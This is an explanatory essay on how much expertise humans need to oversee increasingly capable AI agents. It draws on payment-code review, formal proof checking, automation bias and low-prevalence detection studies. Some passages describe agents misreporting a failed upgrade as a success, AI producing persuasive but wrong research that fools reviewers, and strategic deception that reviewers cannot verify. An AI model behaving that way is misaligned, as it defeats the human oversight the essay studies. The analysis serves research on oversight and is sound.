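# Does overseeing more capable AI agents demand more or less human expertise?

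## What does overseeing an AI agent involve, and what is expertise?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little human input in between. Overseeing one means directing, checking, correcting or stopping its work. Organisations now give agents work that skilled staff used to do, especially programming, and in some settings the law requires a human supervisor. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). That phrase does not specify how much competence overseers need or in which subjects.

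Payment software is a useful example because mistakes in it cost money and agents already write it. Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, runs agents that produce whole code changes unattended. Stripe's *Minions* reports over a thousand merged pull requests a week from these agents (a pull request is a proposed code change that awaits approval), and Stripe later raised the figure to more than 1,300. People review these changes but write none of the code in them.

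A smaller business, such as an online shop, might ask an agent to rewrite the code that charges its customers. The agent returns several thousand changed lines, a summary and a list of passing tests, and someone at the shop has to decide whether the change goes live. This shop is hypothetical, but engineers at Stripe have written about each of the faults described in it below.

### The jobs of oversight

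Approving the finished change is only one part of overseeing an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a "human in the loop" may set the goal, approve a plan, monitor the work, inspect the result or investigate an incident, and that the person sees different information in each role.

Setting the goal means deciding what the rewrite is for and what rules it must follow when handling money. David Benchi, who reviews payment code for Stripe's large customers, says in Stripe's *Reading the signals* that he spends the first fifteen minutes of a review without looking at code, asking only what should happen to the money and what must never happen to it. People can also set goals with much less thought. *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026) reports that a single emoji reaction in a chat can start an agent at Stripe.

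Suppose the shop's agent then proposes a plan to place a hold on the customer's card and then create the order. A careful reader can object that a customer who closes the browser tab between the two steps will have money on hold and no order. But the reader can't tell from the plan whether the agent will handle a broken connection correctly. If the connection fails after the charge goes through but before the shop's server receives confirmation, the server may try again, and the customer pays twice. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains the remedy, which is to attach a unique identifier to each charge so that the payment company recognises a repeat and returns the earlier result. The identifier takes only a line or so of code, and no high-level plan will show whether it is there.

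Watching the run exposes another kind of fault. Liang and Ho, in *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, asked agents to upgrade a payment library and check that everything still worked. Some agents sent requests about customers who did not exist and took the resulting error messages as a sign that the upgrade had succeeded. Someone following the log could have noticed this mistake, which might not have been apparent from a positive summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues on similar grounds that people need to supervise agents during execution, because reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch their errors. In practice, people may not do this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work and found that they rarely watched a run. The interviews took place in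 summer 2025, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made watching seem optional.

The reviewer judges the result and decides whether to accept the work. At the shop, the reviewer reads the changed code, the test results, or both. Auditing comes later. Suppose that a week after launch, a customer complains that the shop took the money and sent nothing, and the error tracker has recorded nothing. Somebody then has to reconstruct what happened.

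This division of labour is older than AI agents. Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which grew out of research on people supervising automated machinery, gives the supervisor five functions: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that there is little point in having an agent if a person must approve every action, so supervision moves mainly to before and after the run. Oversight in the shop therefore depends heavily on whoever writes the rules and whoever investigates the complaint, and one person would not necessarily be good at both.

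### Craft skill, domain knowledge and local knowledge

Expertise also comes in several kinds. Craft skill is the ability to do the task oneself, here to write payment code. Domain knowledge is an understanding of the problem the work is meant to solve, here how cards, declines and refunds behave. Local knowledge is familiarity with this shop and its systems.

A freelance programmer might have the first and little else. She reads the agent's code fluently and thinks a loop that retries declined cards looks tidy, but she does not know that a charge to an expired card will fail again. Benchi describes a business whose software kept retrying cards that could not be charged, which made its approval rate appear to be 43% when it was above 90%. In his experience, the developers who build such systems have "strong development skills, but not always payment skills".

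The shop's payments manager would recognize the problem at once if someone described it to him. He can state the rule, but he cannot read the code, so he has no way to check whether the software follows it.

There are also facts that neither of them could learn from a textbook. Benchi gives the example of code that sends every customer to a confirmation page after payment, including customers who had no need to leave the checkout. The business may ship goods only once that page loads, or nobody may ever have questioned the default. The code looks the same in both cases, so even a consultant who knew both programming and payments well would have to ask somebody who works there. In a large company, understanding the code itself also takes local knowledge. Stripe has hundreds of millions of lines of code built on libraries that exist nowhere else, so an experienced payments engineer from a competitor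 would have a lot to learn before reviewing any of it.

People do review work while lacking one kind of expertise. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Formal rules can also focus on one kind of expertise. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy*, which applies the payment card industry's security standard, calls for reviewers other than the author who are "knowledgeable in code review techniques and secure coding practices". These are craft skills, which the freelance programmer may well have. She could meet both conditions and still approve the loop that retries expired cards.

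### Four meanings of "more expertise"

The prediction that better agents will demand more expertise could mean that each reviewer needs to know more, that reviewers spend longer on each item, that experts work more hours in total, or that more experts are employed. One of these can rise while another falls. The table starts from Stripe's 1,300 changes a week, and everything else in it, including the review times, is invented for illustration.

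| Arrangement | Level of reviewer | Changes to review per week | Time per change | Total hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers review for 20 hours a week each | Ordinary | 1,300 | 30 minutes | 650 | about 33 |
| Agents triple their output, engineers read faster | Ordinary | 3,900 | 15 minutes | 975 | about 49 |
| The same, but reviewers review for 35 hours a week | Ordinary | 3,900 | 15 minutes | 975 | about 28 |
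| Automated checks clear nine changes in ten, senior engineers read the rest for 20 hours a week | Senior | 390 | 60 minutes | 390 | about 20 |

If agents triple their output and reviewers halve the time they give each change, total hours still go up by half. If the company then makes reviewing a full-time job, it needs fewer reviewers than it started with, even though they work more hours in total. The last arrangement requires more skilled reviewers and twice the original time per change, yet total hours fall by 40%. Someone training reviewers would count that as more expertise, because each reviewer needs more skill, while someone paying them would count it as less, because they work fewer hours overall.

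Much of the argument about oversight concerns only one of these quantities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, recommends that organisations relax approval requirements once agents have proved reliable. That would reduce the hours people spend on approvals, but it wouldn't directly change how much they need to know when they are asked for one.

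### Less, more, or a different kind

Some people think oversight will require less expertise because good tests, or the AI itself, can substitute for the reviewer's own knowledge. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that if people can guarantee good test cases, "we can treat the source folder as a complete black box". In Anthropic's study of its own staff (2025), an engineer who did not know Linux well said that the company's AI model, Claude, "does a good job covering for my lack of experience".

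*The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that overseeing more capable agents demands more expertise. It says each advance in capability "quietly raises the bar the overseer must clear" and also takes away the practice that would help the overseer clear it. Some Anthropic staff share this worry, which the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Another Anthropic employee expected that the skill of reviewing AI work "will take longer and require more specialization".

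Benchi expects oversight to require a different kind of expertise. He writes that the code that makes a payment go through is getting cheap to produce, and that the valuable part is now "knowing what the money is supposed to do". Dhanorkar and colleagues see a similar shift in programming generally, from mastery of syntax towards design, critique and review, though they think the final check still takes technical intuition.

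These positions are closer than they sound. The developer who would stop reading code also wants humans to be entirely responsible for the test cases, and nobody can write good test cases for a payment system without knowing about payments. So he thinks people need less craft skill, but his approach still depends on the domain knowledge that Benchi values. The main disagreement is over whether people can check work they could not have done themselves. In the World Economic Forum article, the test of oversight is whether the human "could still do the job without the AI". The optimists rely on what researchers call the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it.

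### Automation bias and the need for a right answer

A reviewer with all the relevant knowledge may still fail to use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the shop's reviewer never looks for double charges because the agent's summary doesn't mention them. In a commission error, the person follows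 a wrong instruction or announcement, for example by approving the upgrade because the agent reported success, even though the log contains error messages. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to stay aware of it.

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about usually having to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar code library. The researchers count this among the signs of automation bias, but the developer had little available evidence to check the model's output against. More knowledge would clearly help someone in that position. It is less clear that it would help a reviewer who already knew enough to spot a fault but approved the work anyway.

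To measure how often reviewers go wrong, for either reason, a researcher has to know which pieces of work were faulty. Approval rates don't show this, because a reviewer who accepts 95 changes out of 100 may have an excellent agent or may be approving work too readily. Medical studies determine which patients have a condition by using a reference standard, which *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines as the best available method for doing so. A gold standard would be a method that makes no errors. A medical test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it identifies. The equivalent for a reviewer is the detection rate, the share of faulty work that the reviewer identifies as faulty.

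If 10 of 100 changes contain a fault, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90 times and has a detection rate of zero. A second reviewer who rejects eight changes, six of them faulty, is right 94 times and has a detection rate of 60%. The two have similar overall accuracy, and without a reference standard we could not compare them even on that.

One way to get a reference standard is to plant the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Another is to test the finished product automatically. Liang and Ho had software make payments, then checked which records appeared in Stripe's system.

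The standard used to judge reviewers can change the result. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A reviewer's decision to reject that analysis would count as a false alarm if the standard were the number, but as a correct detection if it were the method. For a research plan, there may be no number to compare with, and the best available standard is often the opinion of other experts. A study that uses this standard and finds experts to be better reviewers than novices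 has partly measured how much experts agree with each other.

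## Is checking work easier than doing it?

People who expect oversight to need less expertise often start with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring is the usual example. To find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 without a clever method, someone can divide it by each prime in turn until the 24th, 89, goes in exactly. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, a computer can still multiply the factors almost instantly, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a human lifetime.

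Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, 89 is evidence that 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

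The definition doesn't cover "no" answers. It also measures difficulty by the number of steps a computer takes, which may have little to do with how much a person needs to know. Both points limit how well the idea applies to oversight.

### Where a gap seems to exist

Jan Leike applied the idea to AI research. He led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level and use it to work out how to align much stronger systems, or make them do what people intend (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). People would then have to judge research they had not done. Leike thinks they could because "evaluation is often easier than generation" (quoted from an earlier post in Buteau, *Lessons from Jan Leike*). He finds it a lot easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one.

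Leike is describing an expert's experience, though. He may need only an hour to judge an idea that would have taken him a month to find, but he uses the same knowledge for both. The generation-verification gap can therefore be a difference in effort without being a difference in expertise, and labs could use less skilled reviewers only if checking required less expertise.

In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that checking work is sometimes harder than doing it. For example, signing your own name is easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature. But he claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to do.

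In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei sorted tasks by how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, according to Wei's summary, reposted by OKX. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Wei's post, lists his five conditions for easy checking: the answer is objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the answer's real quality, and the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

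Preparation can make work easier to check. A competition problem becomes easy to mark once somebody has written an answer key, and code becomes easier to check once somebody has written thorough tests. The expertise is then needed to write the key or the tests, and whoever writes them can make mistakes too.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. If he is right, agents will improve fastest at work that machines can already check, and people will increasingly review what is left. The average item people review could therefore get harder to check even while checking gets easier overall.

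Wei's example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which anyone can check in a few clicks, is also less convincing than it looks. Those clicks test only what a user normally sees. Someone who made a trial purchase at the online shop with the rewritten payment code would see a successful order, but would not learn that a dropped connection can charge a customer twice.

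### Debuggers and buyers

A well-known saying among programmers suggests that checking work can be harder than doing it. Brian Kernighan wrote in *The Elements of Programming Style*, his 1970s textbook with P. J. Plauger, that debugging is twice as hard as writing a program in the first place. Anyone who writes the cleverest code they can is therefore not clever enough to debug it. The problem could be worse with AI agents, because the system writing the code may be cleverer than the person reading it.

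Debugging is harder than reviewing, however, because a debugger has to find the cause of a fault and repair it, while a reviewer can send the work back. One commenter on an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), says that a good reviewer who can't follow some code asks for an explanation or a simpler version. This works when reviewers know they are confused, but the same commenter thinks the danger lies in code they have misread but feel sure about. Another commenter points out that authors can stay within what they understand, while reviewers have to deal with whatever the author chose to do.

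Wentworth argues that people are poor judges of most things they buy. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find faults he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen may hold his neck at a bad angle, but his neck hurts only later, and it takes some investigation to find out why. Because customers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem, since they don't know what to pay attention to.

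He also denies that most practical problems are in NP. To put "is this the best fridge for me?" in that form, he would have to write a test that only the best fridge for him would pass, and he has no idea how. More computing power would not help. The same goes for a biology paper that doesn't contain enough information for him to confirm its result.

Wentworth is arguing against Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who he believes thinks verification is generally easy. Several people replied that he was disputing the wrong claim. One wrote that the claim is only that verification is easier than generation, and said that this was also Christiano's point. Hidden faults in a fridge count against that claim only if building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults. Another commenter said he can tell a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make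 one.

The replies are right that reviewing is easier than building, but an organisation choosing reviewers also needs to know whether a particular person can review well enough. A shopper may be bad at choosing a fridge even though choosing one is easier than building one.

How much reviewers need to know also depends on what they are checking. One participant in the discussion says he can usually approve a colleague's finished code change much faster than he could write it, but he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without local knowledge of the full project plan.

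### Work that is made to look good

Wentworth further objected, in a 2022 discussion of Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, that training an AI to produce research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards it for fooling the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines optimise for it.

Another participant illustrated the worry with hypothetical numbers. If 2<sup>200</sup> possible texts look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2<sup>100</sup> of those are correct, an AI that produces one of them at random has about one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of being correct. Longer study would reduce the number of persuasive texts, perhaps to 2<sup>150</sup> if Christiano spent five years on them, but most would still be wrong.

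Christiano replied that the same counting argument would apply to human authors, yet their work isn't almost always persuasive and wrong. The calculation depends on the AI choosing at random among persuasive texts, which no real author does. Wentworth answered that people can examine how they arrived at their own ideas, which gives them evidence beyond the finished text. Christiano agreed that fooling someone is easier when the review is short. But when the review is long and well-informed critics point out holes, he thinks "it rapidly becomes easier to just do good work", depending on the subject. He thinks recognising good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, and places alignment research somewhere in the middle.

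In the same discussion, Leike said that people probably can't reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals. He was fairly optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistants that help find flaws are better at judging proposals than at producing them.

Neither man was arguing for unskilled reviewers. One reason Christiano gave for people to keep doing alignment research themselves was that being very good at it makes them more likely to know what to look for when an AI does it. On this view, checking work instead of doing it saves experts time, but the reviewer still has to be an expert. *A minimal viable product for alignment* was written when AI systems could do little research, but Buteau also quotes a January 2026 post in which Leike says alignment is still on "easy mode" because models "aren't really superhuman yet".

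### Confirming a flaw and ruling flaws out

Checking work can mean confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out or establishing that no serious flaw exists. Anyone who can run a program can confirm that a particular input makes it crash, but to show that no input does, a reviewer has to account for every possible input.

Checking work can require specialists even when it is easier than doing the work. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. Independent security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic assessed 1,752 of the reports that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. But outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the 23,019 reports by late May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic attributed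 the backlog to a shortage of people to check the work. Checking all 23,019 would have shown which reports were right, but not whether the model had missed any vulnerabilities.

Some flaws are hard to confirm because nothing visibly breaks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software violates an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a program might charge a customer twice while otherwise running normally. A reviewer needs domain knowledge to recognise this as a bug.

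Wentworth argues that if an AI system's safety requires a property that people can't verify, being able to verify a hundred other properties does not solve the problem. He suggests the absence of strategic deception as a possible example. A commenter replied that deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can test for, so the tests give some evidence about how dangerous a system is. That seems right, but the tests show only that testers didn't find certain flaws.

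### Proofs that nobody has to read

A mathematical proof can settle a question for every possible case, and computers can now check proofs. To use a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts each step of the proof only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker "will reject any invalid proof" and the AI has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

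The strongest evidence that better AI can reduce the skill that checking takes comes from Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a proof in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, which would take a person about 90 weeks to read at one line a second for 40 hours a week. Nobody has to read it all, because Lean checks the proof automatically. A person still has to check that the theorem is stated correctly, but the theorem takes only one sentence: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

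In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month, settling a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Short calculations exist for the determinant of even a very large grid, but the proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's width. According to Aaronson, both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, so a specialist can accept the result without following the argument.

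### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

A specialist would still have to read the statement. Correctly stated, VP ≠ VNP means that for every fixed power proposed as a limit, some grid needs more operations than the limit allows. If someone swapped the order and wrote that for each grid, some limit is too low, the statement would be trivially true, because a limit of zero operations is too low for any grid with more than one row. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement. The specialist would also have to check which number system the statement uses. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same operation, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate.

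Mistakes like this can also go unnoticed in ordinary business rules. Suppose the online shop wants a proof that refunds never exceed the original charge, and an agent writes the rule in Lean as "charge minus refund is at least zero". If the amounts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 20 − 50 as 0. The rule is then true of every program, including one that refunds £50 on a £20 order. The rule would look right to the payments manager. A Lean programmer who knew nothing about payments could spot the problem, but might not notice that the shop had left out a rule about double charges.

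Experts make such errors too. Cryspen, a company that produces formally verified cryptography, wrote a formal specification for ML-KEM, an encryption method standardised in the United States. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company, found that the specification described a different function from the published standard. The error dated from the first version, which Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, added in August 2024. The company had also set its proof tool to accept the relevant part without proof, while its status file listed that part as verified. Symbolic Software points out that finishing the proofs would not have helped, because they would have shown that the code matched the wrong function. Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it is important to be precise about what verification guarantees, and that Cryspen had begun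 revising its documentation.

Specifying what software should do can be a large job, and Wentworth thinks that doing it in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem avoided most of that work by using specifications that programmers had, in effect, already written as fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they turned tests from 123 open-source libraries into statements that a program will exit normally on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude also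 found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verification of this kind used to take years of expert effort. The project took a few weeks, so it saved craft skill. That saving was possible partly because "does not crash" means much the same thing for every library. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simulated RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. A company that runs one of the libraries in a multi-threaded server needs someone who will notice that the proof does not cover that use.

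Those assumptions can be hard to find. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation examined the published proofs for SP1, a system that produces evidence that a computation ran correctly, and listed their assumptions. These included the accuracy of the authors' translation of the official processor specification into Lean and the consistency of the computer's memory. This kind of audit requires knowing both the proof language and the system.

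Still, there is far less to read. Liang (2026), in *Why Lean?*, cites a paper's estimate that people can skip 95% to 99% of the proofs in a project if they trust Lean and its main mathematical library. The share depends on how much of the project is definitions. Machines can also help check the rest. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from the main Python program into Lean, and tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. Such tests can catch a copy that differs from the original, but they can't show whether the original does what its users want.

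In a project that Vaughan (2026) describes, the human supervisor wrote no code or proofs, but gave direction and compared the specifications with published standards. Switching to another AI model made little difference to quality, which Vaughan credits to the automated checks. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026), by GitHub and Microsoft researchers, presents a prototype that takes a similar approach to ordinary software. A team reviews and signs off what the software should do, and a proof checker, supplemented by tests, replaces most line-by-line reading. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from building proofs to specification and modelling. Specification and modelling take skill, and few programmers have been trained to do them.

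Proof checkers help only when somebody can state what the work should achieve. Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about having AI do work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and less optimistic about conceptual work. The table applies the same reasoning to the tasks above. Its last column is a judgement of who could do each check competently, since none of these sources measured that directly.

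| Task | What the check consists of | Expertise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | Multiplying the factors | Almost none |
| Proving a known conjecture in Lean | Running the checker, then reading the formal statement, its definitions and any axioms | Domain knowledge of the mathematics, and enough craft skill to read Lean |
| Proving that a library does not crash | Running the checker, then comparing its assumptions with how the library will run | Some craft skill in verification, and local knowledge of the system |
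| Implementing a published standard | Comparing the formal specification with the standard, then running the checker and tests | Domain knowledge of the standard, and craft skill in reading specifications |
| Confirming a reported security flaw | Reproducing the fault and judging its effects | Craft skill in security, plus domain knowledge for logic bugs |
| Rewriting a shop's payment code | Deciding what must and must not happen to the money, then testing, proving or reading the code | Domain and local knowledge, plus craft skill wherever tests and proofs fall short |
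| Fact-checking an essay | Tracing each claim to a reliable source | Domain knowledge, and a lot of time |
| Proposing a new research direction | Looking for hidden flaws in an argument that no experiment can yet settle | Domain knowledge and probably craft skill, close to what the author needs |

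## How does the reviewer's task change as agents improve?

As agents improve, fewer of their changes contain faults, but the remaining faults tend to be harder to see, and they come with more convincing explanations. Because agents' work is quick and cheap, people also ask for more of it, including work in fields the reviewer doesn't know.

These changes affect the demand for expertise differently. Subtle faults, for example, require reviewers to know more, while a larger volume of work mainly requires more hours of review. A better agent can still leave a company with more faults if the volume of its work grows faster than its fault rate falls.

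### Fewer faults per change, more faults in total

The number of faults that get past review depends partly on the reviewer's detection rate:

faults passed = items × fault rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the online shop replaces Agent A with a better one, Agent B. Agent B makes three times as many changes, and a much smaller share of them are faulty. But its faults are subtler, so the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. The reviewer also wrongly flags some sound changes, and the share of sound changes flagged is the false-alarm rate. The numbers are illustrative.

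| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 300 |
| Faulty changes | 20 (20%) | 12 (4%) |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Faults caught | 16 | 4.8 |
| Faults passed | 4 | 7.2 |
| Faults passed per change | 4% | 2.4% |
| False alarms, at a rate of 5% | 4 | 14.4 |
| Share of flags that are real | 80% | 25% |

Each of Agent B's changes is safer after review, but the shop ends up with almost twice as many faults as with Agent A. To keep the total at 4, the reviewer would have to catch 8 of the 12 faults, or 67%. The reviewer caught 80% of Agent A's faults, but Agent B's are harder to find.

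The reviewer's flags also become less reliable. Four in five are correct with Agent A, but only one in four with Agent B, even though the reviewer is no more likely to flag sound work. Colleagues who keep investigating false alarms may start to ignore the correct flags too.

A detection rate of 40% is close to what experts have achieved on planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors planted in its ratings and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ones. With Agent B's 300 changes, those rates would produce about 5 correct flags and 29 false ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those an AI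 makes on its own.

### Rare faults and attention

People miss things more often when those things are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues.<br>

In that summary, participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

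*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It used signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to distinguish targets from other things separately from how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Rarity had a large effect on how much evidence people wanted but no reliable effect on their ability. When targets are rare, people want more evidence, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms.

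The difference matters because a reviewer can change a threshold without learning anything new. The theory measures ability as *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the shop's example, *d′* falls from about 2.5 to 1.4, so Agent B's faults are harder to tell from sound code. If rarity alone had cut the detection rate to 40%, *d′* would have stayed at 2.5 and the false-alarm rate would have dropped to about 0.3%. The reviewer could then have returned to catching 80% of faults by being more suspicious, which would have raised the false-alarm rate to 5%. With a *d′* of 1.4, catching 80% by being more suspicious would produce many more false alarms, and the reviewer could avoid them only by getting better at recognising faults.

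Experts, too, seem to miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, which kept the share of cancers at about 1%. The radiologists, who had between 5 and 30 years of experience, missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. However, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, which may explain part of the difference.

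Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar difference, along with many more false alarms. The original screening had caught 61% of the cancers in their sample and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Radiologists who later read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. These radiologists were not the original readers, and they lacked the patient histories the original readers had.

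Boredom may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had wandered. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of their analyses. Caruso and colleagues emphasise the threshold instead, but neither explanation suggests that more training in the subject would solve the problem. Catching rare faults mainly requires working arrangements that keep reviewers attentive.

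The size of the effect in code review is uncertain. Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, which covers Agent B's 4%, but few had rates above 10%. The comparison was always with a rate near 50%. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. The effect was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and code reviewers rarely find out so quickly. In some classification tasks without such feedback, people do the opposite and start counting more borderline cases as targets. A reviewer who sees few real faults might start objecting to harmless details.

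Searching a picture also takes seconds, while reviewing code or a document can take an hour. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes the closest parallel, an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock asked three groups to pick out malicious emails that made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the total. The review concludes that attackers have the advantage when attacks are rare.

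### Subtler faults

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that stronger systems make subtler mistakes. In the study, 15 AI models solved problems and judged one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors didn't simply come from a harder set of problems.

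The weak models often contradicted themselves, which revealed their errors. The strong ones tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Similarly, if an agent writing a payment system wrongly assumes that every refund is for the full amount, its code, tests and summary may all agree, and a reviewer could have trouble noticing the error.

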